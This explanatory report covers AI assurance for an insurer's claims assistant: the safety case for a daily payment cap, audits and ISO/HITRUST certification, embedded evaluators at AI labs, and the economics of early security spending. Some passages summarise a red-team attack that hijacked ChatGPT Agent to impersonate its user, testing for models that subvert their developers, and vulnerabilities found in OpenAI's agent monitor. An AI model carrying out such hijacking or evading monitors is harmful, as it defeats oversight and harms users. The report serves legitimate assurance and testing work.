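The finance director has accepted a possible loss of £10,000 a day and wants to know whether that figure is right. The team writes a claim narrow enough to check: the live claims assistant cannot pay out more than £10,000 between one midnight and the next unless a named manager approves more. The claim doesn't cover payments that handlers make themselves, or whether the customers deserved the money.

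The argument takes four steps, each with its own evidence and at least one assumption.

| Step | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can reach money only through the payment tool | The bank's list of keys that can make payments | Nobody has added a key since |
| The tool pays no more than £200 at a time | Code review, and a test in which it pays £200 and refuses £201 | Every amount is in pounds |
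| It makes no more than 50 payments a day, so the total is at most 50 × £200 | Ten copies of the assistant send 200 requests at once, and the dummy ledger shows exactly 50 payments | The bank makes one payment per request |
| Only a named manager can raise the cap or reset the counter | Permission list, and failed attempts from the assistant's account | Managers don't share passwords |

The third test sends its requests simultaneously because two copies of the assistant might both read the counter at 49 and both pay.

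The assumption about the bank is the most likely to make the claim false. If the connection fails after the bank has paid but before it confirms, the tool may send the request again. The counter then records one payment while the bank makes two, and ten such duplicates could take a day's total to £12,000. The insurer's tests would miss this if its dummy payment service never drops a connection.

An honest case also includes the evidence against it. Suppose the team compares 90 days of bank statements with the counter and finds a day with 51 payments, one of them a duplicate. The assumption is false and the case fails, even though the total that day was only £7,300 because most claims are for less than £200. The engineers give every payment a unique reference, have the bank reject repeated references, and test the tool by deliberately breaking its connections. They keep the duplicate in the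 written case, next to the repair, so that the next reader knows where to look first.

Finally, the team lists the events that would reopen the case: a change to the payment tool, its permissions or the bank's interface, a second system paying from the same account, or any day on which the statement and the counter disagree. A new model is not on the list, because no step depends on what the model writes. By contrast, a case that the assistant rarely mistakes a missing invoice for an attached one would rest on tests of one model with one system prompt, so it would expire whenever either changed.

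METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, applies a similar rule when it reviews developers' written cases. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR promised to update its review if later changes to the public version materially affected its opinions. For another Anthropic report, METR published its original and updated reviews in May, with an appendix on how they differ.

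### Four kinds of check

**Internal review.** A colleague from outside the project can check the case for the £10,000 limit in a day or two. She knows the insurer's systems and can put questions directly to the payments engineer. But she may miss the same problems her colleagues missed, and she may hesitate to criticise people she has to keep working with.

**Independent testing.** Outsiders attack the system and report what they achieved. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two vulnerabilities that the testers at first thought were useless to an attacker because of other protections. The testers then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, which let them control the computer systems it was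 using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The combined attack worked about half the time. A review of OpenAI's security policies would have been unlikely to find it.

In an **audit of a management process**, the auditor checks whether the organisation follows suitable rules. He reads the insurer's policies, interviews staff and picks perhaps ten releases to see whether the right person signed each one. He may never test the claims assistant itself.

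A certification body compares one version of a product with published requirements. This suits a card reader that stays the same for years. The claims assistant can change whenever somebody edits its prompt or uploads a policy document, and the certificate would then describe an earlier version.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's "AI management system", meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and ways of correcting mistakes. A certificate confirms that an auditor found such a system in place and working, but not that any model is free of vulnerabilities. An insurer could hold one while its AI assistant had a serious flaw, provided the insurer could show that it used a sound process for finding and treating flaws.

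Companies often also hold certification to the older ISO/IEC 27001, which covers general information security. HITRUST, a US organisation best known for certifying security in healthcare, has offered a certification for the security of AI systems since late 2024.

| Scheme | What the auditor examines | What a certificate leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the organisation governs its development and use of AI, with 38 reference controls | Whether an attacker can deceive a particular model |
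| ISO/IEC 27001 | How the organisation manages information security, with 93 reference controls such as access rights and backups | Most problems specific to language models, including prompt injection |
| HITRUST AI security certification | Whether a named system has the required protections, with up to 44 controls specific to AI | How often a determined attacker gets past those protections |

The two ISO standards share a structure, so an insurer already certified to ISO/IEC 27001 can extend its existing risk register and internal audits. HITRUST's scheme applies to a particular system, so it covers the claims assistant more directly. The insurer would still need testers to measure the attack success rate.

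An ISO certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. An insurer might replace its model four times in that period without losing the certificate, because the auditor certified how it manages changes. A customer who wants to know about the current model should therefore also ask for the latest test report.

Customers should also read the scope printed on the certificate. An insurer could have the team that runs its motor insurance chatbot certified and put the logo on every page of its website, although no auditor had looked at its claims assistant. Customers should read references to a standard just as carefully, because a company can borrow ideas from a standard without any auditor checking the result. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, includes ISO 42001 among the standards that inform its approach to risk.

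### Does certification become paperwork?

Sceptics expect an organisation that wants a certificate to produce whatever the auditor will read, and there is some evidence for this. Executives in Cobalt's survey were far more confident about repair deadlines than practitioners were, so an auditor who mainly interviewed executives would get a much more favourable account than engineers could give. Batzolis and colleagues found a gap between early decisions and later documents, which an auditor may miss if every document is in order. Both findings show how an auditor could be misled, but neither measures how often this happens or compares certified companies with others.

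Supporters answer that many failures begin with a missing owner or a missing record. At OpenAI, for example, the leaders who handled a related incident shortly before the Hugging Face break-in didn't know how serious another team's earlier findings were. Management auditors ask to see an incident register with a named owner, and such a register might have alerted those leaders. But nobody knows whether OpenAI's staff would have read it, even if the company had been certified.

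A fair test of the certificate would compare break-ins at similar companies with and without it, but ISO/IEC 42001 is probably too new for that. For now, certification looks most useful to an organisation that can't say who owns its systems. The insurer has already named its system owners and keeps its records, so it would probably learn more by spending the same money on independent testers.

### Who chooses the auditor, and what the auditor may see

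An auditor selected and paid by the head of claims has a reason not to disappoint him. The largest AI developers face the same problem on a bigger scale. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with the same kind of access as an employee.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less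 favourable terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to have no stake in the company and no financial dependence on it. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. These rules reduce the obvious conflicts of interest, but Anthropic still decides whom to invite.

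OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to run tests, including whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions. It can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment evaluations (tests of whether models behave as intended), and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

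This is much less access than an employee has. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale as saying that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluators' teams. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

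The assessments' narrow scope may matter more than Slack. As thezvi points out, none of the four covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which a management audit would check first.

Time and skilled people are scarce as well. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that external evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a company like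 Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that they will spend most of their capacity just keeping up with the documents.

A small team can still do well on a narrow question. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. METR reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities.

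The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from September 2025, also identifies skills and access to information as obstacles. The government plans a code of ethics and a skills framework as groundwork for a recognised profession, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. These plans are meant to increase the supply of auditors, but they don't help the insurer judge which auditor is competent today. It should therefore ask candidates for an earlier report with the client's name removed, and for the names of the people who would do the work.

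The insurer can avoid several of the labs' problems through its contract. The board's audit committee, rather than the head of claims, should choose the auditor. The auditor should be able to speak to any employee without a manager present, and the report should list anything the auditor asked for but didn't get. The full report should go to the board before anyone at the insurer can edit it.

### What companies had carried out by early December 2026

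The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads or presidents of six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, calls for four layers of checking at each company: internal controls, an internal team that tests them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could both comply while their auditors checked quite different things.

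The White House announced dates two months later, after a meeting on 3 December. It said that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and would aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. Much of the accord therefore had yet to be carried out in early December, although OpenAI counts its four November agreements towards it.

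On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover training, not the use of finished models. They include tamper-proof records of what agents did and an automatic pause when staff don't respond to a serious alert in time (The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives a fuller list).

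Several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The leaders responsible for the run would answer for the case in their performance reviews. This would give them a personal reason to take the case seriously, and perhaps also to play down bad news.

By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that any research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case. The proposal seems to have become a working rule within two months. However, the evidence comes from OpenAI, and the managers with a veto work for the company. Transluce's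 agreement includes access to safety case documentation, which gives at least one outsider a chance to check part of the evidence.

OpenAI would like other companies to accept a similar burden of proof. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, had proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a defined level of capability. They would base the levels partly on perplexity. OpenAI has published perplexity figures for its own models, but it computed them on internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

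## Whether early security work costs less

The insurer's reviews, tests and audits cost money, but their supporters often argue that they pay for themselves because a flaw costs far more to repair after release than during design. *Security-First Approach to API Pipeline Development with Zero-Trust Architecture* (2026) puts the cost of fixing a vulnerability after deployment at 10 to 100 times the cost during coding. *Security Assessment of Software Design using Neural Network* (2013) gives 4 to 8 times, citing earlier research. The difference between 4 and 100 times could change almost any budget, so the source of these figures matters.

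### The origin of the multiplier

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "delayed issue effect" for the belief that an issue takes more effort to resolve the longer it stays in a system. The paper traces nearly all the citations for this belief to the software engineer Barry Boehm, in particular to his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. Boehm first reported the effect in 1976, when programmers still used punch cards. The book combined figures from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. In the larger projects, the cost of a repair rose about a hundredfold before the software was delivered. In small projects, it rose less steeply.

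Nobody can reanalyse those figures, because the original data are unpublished. For two of the four companies, it is also unclear whether "cost" meant hours of work or money.

The reasoning behind the effect is sensible. If the insurer's requirements let the assistant pay into any account a customer names, engineers will write code, tests and staff instructions based on that. Correcting the requirement in the first week means changing one sentence, but a year later the engineers would also have to change everything that depends on it.

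Later evidence varies widely. At workshops on software defects, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that repairs after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much as early ones on large projects, but they didn't supply the raw data. At a NASA centre, certain non-critical defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. Menzies and colleagues also checked a published table that cited nine sources for the rise in repair costs. Only Boehm's book had data from real projects. Several of the others used invented examples, and the source with the steepest rise, a factor of 1,000, gave no data.

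### What 171 projects showed

Menzies and colleagues tested the effect on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, medical devices and web applications. Half of the teams had six people or fewer, and the median project lasted about two months. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method in which developers systematically review their own work and log their time to the minute.

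For each defect, the developers recorded the phases in which it was introduced and removed, and the gap between them was the delay. To measure effort, Menzies and colleagues divided the working time spent on the review or test that removed the defect by the number of defects removed there. The result covers finding the defect, repairing it and checking the repair. This method can overstate the effort of late repairs, because a long test that finds only two defects assigns half its running time to each.

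The median times, in minutes per defect, were:

| Defect introduced in | Removed in first review | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

None of the differences in the table was statistically significant. The study's only significant rise in repair time was for planning mistakes, which took 8 minutes to resolve in a requirements review and 24 in unit testing. The slowest repairs also took longer at later stages. For requirements mistakes, 90% of repairs took no more than 42 minutes in the first review, compared with 126 minutes in system testing.

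Menzies and colleagues conclude that the effect is not a general law. The data are strong evidence against a hundredfold rise in projects like these, but weaker evidence against a modest one. Requirements mistakes took two and a half times as long to fix in integration testing as in the first review. Repair times also varied so much that a real doubling could have gone undetected.

The study also has limits that matter for security. The Team Software Process aims to remove problems early, so its users may have avoided the conditions that make late repairs expensive. The records do not include severity, and about a quarter of the fixes were to documentation. The records also stop before release. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported steep rises before release too, so the absence of one in their data is still evidence against those studies. However, the study did not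 measure the emergency repairs and investigations that a security flaw in a live system can require.

The two multipliers for security flaws don't fill this gap, since one paper states its range in passing and the other repeats an older figure. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2023 study of how required security affects development effort. An insurer planning a budget could use an estimate of what early work costs, but it wouldn't show how much a delay adds to the cost of a repair.

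### Where delay should matter for language models

None of the 171 projects was a language model, so the argument for the claims assistant has to rest on how such systems work rather than on measured repair costs. Menzies and colleagues think the delayed issue effect may persist for the basic architecture of a large system, such as the design of an aircraft carrier, while smaller parts, such as its lift controls, remain easy to change.

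The claims assistant has both kinds of part. The costs below are invented estimates for a small team, and they cover repair work only.

| Flaw | Early repair | Repair after release | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system prompt lacks an instruction | £300 | £300 | 1 |
| The payment tool doesn't check for an attachment | £1,000 | £1,500 | 1.5 |
| The training cases contain bank details | £2,000 | £20,000 | 10 |
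| One model both reads e-mails and controls payments | £3,000 | £45,000 | 15 |

Adding a line to the prompt and rerunning the tests costs the same at any time. Adding the missing attachment check costs slightly more later because somebody has to relearn the code and arrange an urgent release. Removing bank details from the cases takes a short program before training, but afterwards the insurer must also train a new model, repeat every test on it, and find and delete the old weights. Separating the model that reads e-mails from the ability to make payments is a design decision at first, but once the system is running, it means rewriting most of the software around the model.

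These multiples depend on the insurer's retraining schedule. If it trains a new version every three months anyway, it can remove the bank details before the next run, and the extra repair cost almost disappears. However, the flaw then stays in the live system for up to three months.

Waiting can occasionally make a repair unnecessary. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the CaMeL tests even without CaMeL, so a company that had rebuilt its system to guard against an older model's weakness might have spent some of the money unnecessarily. A better base model would not solve the problem with the bank details, because the insurer would train it on the same cases.

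### A break-even rule

Suppose the insurer can buy a design review for a price C. The system has n flaws, and the review catches a share d of them. Each flaw costs c to fix early and k times as much to fix late. Without the review, the insurer pays nkc for repairs. With it, the bill is C for the review, dnc for the flaws it catches and (1 − d)nkc for those it misses. The review therefore pays for itself on repair costs alone when

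k > 1 + C / (dnc)

If the review costs £60,000 and catches half of 40 flaws that cost £1,500 each to fix early, dnc is £30,000 and k must exceed 3. Other checks have very different thresholds, even with the same early repair cost:

| Check | Price | Share caught | Flaws in the system | k must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | £60,000 | 50% | 40 | 3 |
| The same review of a simpler system | £60,000 | 50% | 10 | 9 |
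| Automated scan | £6,000 | 30% | 40 | 1.33 |

At a multiplier of 4, the £60,000 review saves a net £30,000. At 1.5, closer to what Menzies and colleagues measured, it loses £45,000. At 100, it would save nearly £3 million, but each late repair would cost £150,000 and all 40 would cost £6 million, which is implausible for a system that a few engineers maintain.

Catching a few expensive flaws can justify the whole review. If 16 of the 20 flaws it catches have a multiplier of 1.5 and four have a multiplier of 10, the average is 3.2 and the review just pays for itself, but without those four it would lose money. The insurer should therefore focus an early review on the training data and the division of permissions, and leave the wording of prompts to the automated tests.

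The rule assumes that someone eventually repairs every flaw, but Cobalt's customers had resolved only 38.4% of their serious AI findings. If the insurer repaired late flaws at that rate but fixed everything the review caught, k would have to exceed 7.8, because unrepaired flaws add nothing to the repair bill. The insurer therefore has to count the losses that the review prevents as well as repair costs.

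Let q be the chance that someone exploits a late flaw before it is fixed, and ℓ the resulting loss. The review then pays when

dn[(k − 1)c + qℓ] > C

Even if late repairs cost no more than early ones (k = 1), the £60,000 review is worthwhile if the 20 flaws it catches would each have caused an expected loss of more than £3,000. A flaw reaches that threshold if it has a 30% chance of leading to a fraud that hits the £10,000 payment cap on one day, or a 7.5% chance of leading to one that runs over a weekend and costs £40,000. For a system that pays strangers, the review could easily save more by preventing fraud than by making repairs cheaper.

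The insurer can estimate its own multiplier by recording, for every repair, the hours spent and the stages at which the flaw was introduced and fixed. Collecting enough data will take time, since Menzies and colleagues excluded projects with fewer than 30 defects. The insurer should also record the cost of investigating and notifying customers separately, so that it doesn't count the same expense as both a repair and a loss.

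### How much to spend in total

The break-even rule applies to one check at a time. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) is about how much a company should spend on security in total.

Their model calculates the expected loss by multiplying the chance of an attack, the chance v that an attack succeeds, and the loss if it does. If the chance of an attack is 80%, a quarter of attacks succeed and a successful attack costs £3 million, the expected loss is £600,000.

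The breach function, S(z, v), gives the chance that an attack succeeds after the company spends an extra amount z. Gordon and Loeb assume that each additional pound reduces this chance by less than the pound before. The company should keep spending until the last pound reduces the expected loss by one pound.

Suppose that spending z leaves the insurer with an expected loss of £600,000 / (1 + z/£100,000), one of the forms that Gordon and Loeb analyse. The last pound spent reduces the expected loss by one pound when (1 + z/£100,000)² = 6, so the best z is £100,000 × (√6 − 1), or about £145,000.

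| Extra spending | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £600,000 | £600,000 |
| £50,000 | £400,000 | £450,000 |
| £100,000 | £300,000 | £400,000 |
| £145,000 | £245,000 | £390,000 |
| £300,000 | £150,000 | £450,000 |
| £500,000 | £100,000 | £600,000 |

Spending £500,000 leaves the insurer no better off than spending nothing. The total cost changes slowly near the best amount, £145,000. If the insurer spends £100,000 instead, it is only about £10,000 worse off, so it doesn't need to know the best amount precisely.

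Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of breach functions, the best amount to spend on security never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. Here that limit is about £221,000. The best amount is often well below the limit, although people commonly quote the 37% as a target.

The Gordon-Loeb model also implies that the weakest point should not always get the most spending. In one family of functions, extremely vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the best extra spending is zero. With one set of figures, Gordon and Loeb found that investment was worthwhile only when the chance of a successful attack was between about 10% and 70%. If nobody can make a language model reliably resist persuasion, the insurer may gain little from spending on its resistance and much more from improving the payment tool. This depends on the actual breach function, which the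 insurer would have to estimate.

### When the 37% limit fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit applies to every breach function that meets their assumptions. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not, by constructing functions that meet the assumptions but for which the best amount to spend is close to half of the expected loss. After dropping one technical condition on how smoothly the function changes, Willemson found cases in which the best amount approaches the whole expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) notes that mathematicians have extended the limit to many other functions, but that it does not always hold.

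In Willemson's examples, a large enough investment removes the threat completely or almost completely. Suppose a £500,000 redesign eliminated the insurer's entire expected loss of £600,000, with each pound spent removing an equal share. Every pound would save £1.20, so the insurer should pay for the whole redesign, although it costs 83% of the expected loss. Removing a permission can work like this, because a payment that the software can't make is no longer a risk.

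Fixed costs can also raise the best amount to spend above the limit. Gordon and Loeb assume that a company already has basic security staff and equipment, so even a small extra sum buys some improvement. If the insurer first had to spend £100,000 on a test environment that reduced no risk by itself, the best amount to spend would rise to £245,000, or 41% of the expected loss. This would still be worthwhile, because spending and the remaining expected loss would total £490,000, compared with £600,000 if the insurer spent nothing.

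Gordon and Loeb's original model treats the chance of an attack as fixed, whereas fraudsters choose their targets. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also decides how much to invest. The defender's best spending is then generally higher than the original model recommends and can be as much as the entire potential loss. It can also jump from nothing to full investment when the system's initial vulnerability changes slightly.

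Attacks also tend to come in clusters, for example after someone publishes a flaw. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) models this by having each attack temporarily raise the chance of another. In one simulation, each attack directly triggers 0.6 more on average, which eventually makes attacks two and a half times as frequent as they would otherwise be. Protection in the model also loses value as technology ages. In the simulations, a company that adjusts its spending as attacks arrive does better than one that fixes its budget in advance.

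This is an argument against spending everything early. If a wording that deceives the claims assistant starts to circulate, the insurer will need money for new filters and extra handlers that week. A reserve can't replace an early decision about permissions, though, because a redesign takes much longer than a wave of fraud lasts. The simulations compare the strategies under assumed conditions. Callegaro and colleagues had too little public loss data to model how the size of losses changes during a cluster.

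### What breach-cost surveys leave out

All these models require an estimate of the loss, and many companies take one from IBM's annual survey. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes the survey as the report that security teams use to justify the next year's budget. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the 2026 study, and IBM sponsored and analysed it. It covers breaches at 602 organisations in 16 countries between March 2025 and February 2026.

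The average breach cost $4.99 million, 12% more than a year earlier. Several figures concern AI, and they are easy to confuse:

| Type of incident | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Breach in which the attacker used AI, for example to create a deepfake | $6 million |
| Model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model | $6 million |
| Incident involving staff use of unapproved AI tools | $5.39 million |

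The first figure comes from IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), the second from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* and the third from ComplexDiscovery's *Policy Without Control* (2026). Only model inversion is necessarily an attack on an AI system. The first row includes telephone calls in which a criminal imitates the finance director's voice, even if the victim has never used a language model.

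More than 20% of the organisations reported a breach that targeted their AI models or applications. The most common causes were badly configured cloud services and compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins, at 27% each. These findings support spending on ordinary security around a model, but they don't show whether spending earlier would have cost less.

The extra $1 million cost of breaches in which attackers used AI may have little to do with AI. According to IBM, these attacks were most concentrated in financial services and energy. Breaches in financial services cost an average of $6.3 million, so the industries attacked could explain part of the difference.

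IBM also reports that organisations making extensive use of AI and automation in security had breach costs $1.93 million lower than those using none. IBM, which sells security software and consulting, calls this a saving. Organisations that can afford such tools probably also have more staff and better backups, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tools. The same problem affects an earlier edition of IBM's report, in which remote work added $131,212 to the average cost, according to American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach*. Companies with many remote workers differ from others in ways that could also affect breach costs.

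The average cost of a breach in the UK fell to £3.13 million. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) suggests that investment in security is helping. That may be right, but a different mix of victims could also have lowered the average. National and regional samples can be small. IBM's sample for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg has 34 organisations (IBM, 2026), so one breach that cost $34 million more than the others would raise the average by $1 million.

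Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, which is the main problem with using these figures as evidence for prevention. A company whose early work had prevented every attack could not have taken part. The averages therefore show the cost of a breach that has already happened, but the insurer also needs to know how likely one is.

Suppose a breach would cost the insurer the UK average of £3.13 million. If the chance of a breach is 19% a year, the expected loss is about £600,000 and, by the curve used earlier, the insurer should spend about £145,000 more. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is about £63,000. On the same curve, the first extra pound would then save only 63p, so the insurer should spend nothing more.

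## Whether security investment wins customers and reputation

Supporters of early security work say it attracts customers and gives a company a better reputation than its rivals, as well as reducing repair bills and losses. The Gordon-Loeb model can't be used to test the claims about customers and reputation, because it includes only what an attack would cost. Malliouris and Simpson (2019), in *The stock market impact of information security investments*, point out that such models tend to neglect secondary benefits. If security brings in business, the insurer should spend more than the £145,000 it calculated earlier.

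### Six routes to an advantage

Suppose a building society is choosing an insurer to provide home insurance to its borrowers. Good security could help an insurer win the contract, and it could also benefit the insurer in other ways. Each kind of benefit would leave different evidence.

| Route | How it could help the insurer | What would have to be observed |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to regulated markets | The building society considers only certified insurers | Tenders that exclude uncertified bidders, and profit from them above the cost of certification |
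| Faster procurement | Existing test reports answer the buyer's questions | Fewer days from enquiry to signature than in similar bids without reports |
| Customer trust | More people buy or renew policies | Higher sales to customers who saw the security evidence than to similar customers who didn't |
| Fewer incidents | Customers have less reason to leave | Fewer incidents than at similar companies that look for them equally hard |
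| Quicker recovery | Customers return sooner after an incident | A faster return of sales after incidents of similar severity |
| Quicker releases | New features arrive before rivals' | A shorter time from idea to release, with no more faults afterwards |

Every row requires a comparison, which is usually missing. An insurer with excellent security may also have better managers, more money and friendlier call centres, any of which could explain its sales. An insurer that looks harder for incidents will find more of them, so it may appear less secure than a careless rival.

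Advai, a company that tests AI systems, argued in a case study that the UK government published in December 2023 that assurance should come "first not last". Advai attacks a client's language model, uses the results to strengthen it, and sets limits on what the model may output. It says this framework ensures compliance with regulation, which fosters trust and wider acceptance.

The case study doesn't identify a client or give figures for sales, contracts or incidents. It is a supplier's account of its own product, although it appears on a government website. Advai admits that the work needs continuous spending and can't guarantee full protection. Its more modest claim, that a company which knows how its model fails can choose uses that avoid those failures, is easier to believe. The insurer did this when it stopped relying on the model to detect whether an invoice was attached.

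### PwC's simulation

In *Quantifying the value of Responsible AI* (Golbin-Blumenfeld, Bernard and De Lallo, 2025), the consulting firm PwC simulated two groups of imaginary companies over five years. One group spent just enough on AI safeguards to meet its industry's legal requirements. The other spent an extra 10% of its AI budget on a fuller programme. The model had 22 variables, including AI adoption, budgets and regulation, and PwC ran it through tens of thousands of scenarios. The companies with the fuller programme reached valuations up to 4% higher and revenues up to 3.5% higher.

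PwC's "Responsible AI" includes work on bias, unreliable answers and legal compliance as well as security, so the result doesn't show what security alone contributes. "Up to" describes the best outcomes, and PwC gives no average. The gains were smaller in highly regulated sectors, which probably include insurance. PwC also sells advice on such programmes, although it calls its results "directional rather than exact".

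The simulation depends heavily on how often AI incidents happen, which nobody knows. PwC started from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024. PwC estimated that about one million medium-sized and large organisations use AI, which gives an incident rate of about 0.02% a year. It then assumed that only one publicised incident in ten reaches the database and that unpublicised incidents are ten times as common as publicised ones. Together, these assumptions raise the rate to about 2%. Both are guesses, and the benefit of preventing incidents changes in proportion to them.

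| Assumptions used | Incidents per year | Incidents averted if the programme halves the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both factors of ten | 2% of companies | One per 100 firm-years |
| One factor of ten | 0.2% | One per 1,000 firm-years |
| Neither | 0.02% | One per 10,000 firm-years |

A firm-year is one company operating for one year. If the lowest rate were right, a hundred companies running the programme for a century could together avert only one incident. Halving the risk is also the best result PwC reports. In US financial services, which is already heavily regulated, the programme cut the risk by a third.

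Even the 2% rate can't easily explain a 4% gain in value. At that rate, a company has about a 10% chance of an incident over five years. In the simulation, companies without the fuller programme regained 90% of their earlier value within 25 weeks, so the lasting loss was at most about 10%. A programme that prevented every incident would therefore raise a company's expected long-run value by only about 1% (10% of 10%).

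Most of the gain probably comes from what PwC calls a "trust halo", which raises value and revenue even in scenarios without an incident. A simulation can calculate the effects of a link between safeguards, trust and sales, but it can't show that the link exists. To support the link, PwC cites earlier research in which trust accounted for 31% of the variation in companies' performance. That is a correlation, and people may trust a company partly because it is successful.

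### Share prices after breaches and AI incidents

Event studies use share prices to measure how investors react to news. Researchers estimate how a share would normally have moved on a given day, based on its past relationship with the market, and subtract that from its actual movement. They then add up this difference, called the abnormal return, over several days.

Malliouris and Simpson illustrate the calculation with Capita, an outsourcing company. On 6 December 2017, the day a Capita subsidiary renewed a security certificate, the market rose 0.195%. Based on past performance, Capita's shares should have risen 0.039%. They rose 0.787%, so the abnormal return was 0.748%.

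In the preprint *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues applied this method to incidents reported in the news between 2012 and 2022. The victims' shares fell by an average of 0.89% more than expected. This result was highly significant under ordinary statistical tests, but not after corrections for share prices becoming more volatile around an incident and for similarities between the victims. The second correction matters because, if fifty technology companies' shares tend to move together, their falls are weaker evidence than fifty independent falls would be.

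Data breaches were the exception, with an average loss of 1.3% of market value, and companies in the health sector lost 5.2%. Maréchal and colleagues found no evidence that ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) had a significant effect, or that financial companies suffered more than others. They put the average loss from a data breach at $1.9 billion. A fall of 1.3% costs that much only at a company worth roughly $150 billion, so the dollar figure mainly reflects a few very large companies and is no use for estimating the loss at a medium-sized insurer.

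It is unclear how long the damage lasts. Maréchal and colleagues cite one study in which the fall in share price was significant only on the day after the announcement. In another, by Lending, Minnick and Schorno (2018), breached companies' shares were still 3.5% behind after a year. That study also found that banks lost deposits and other companies lost sales. These losses are better evidence than share prices that customers leave after a breach, and they support the claim that preventing incidents protects revenue.

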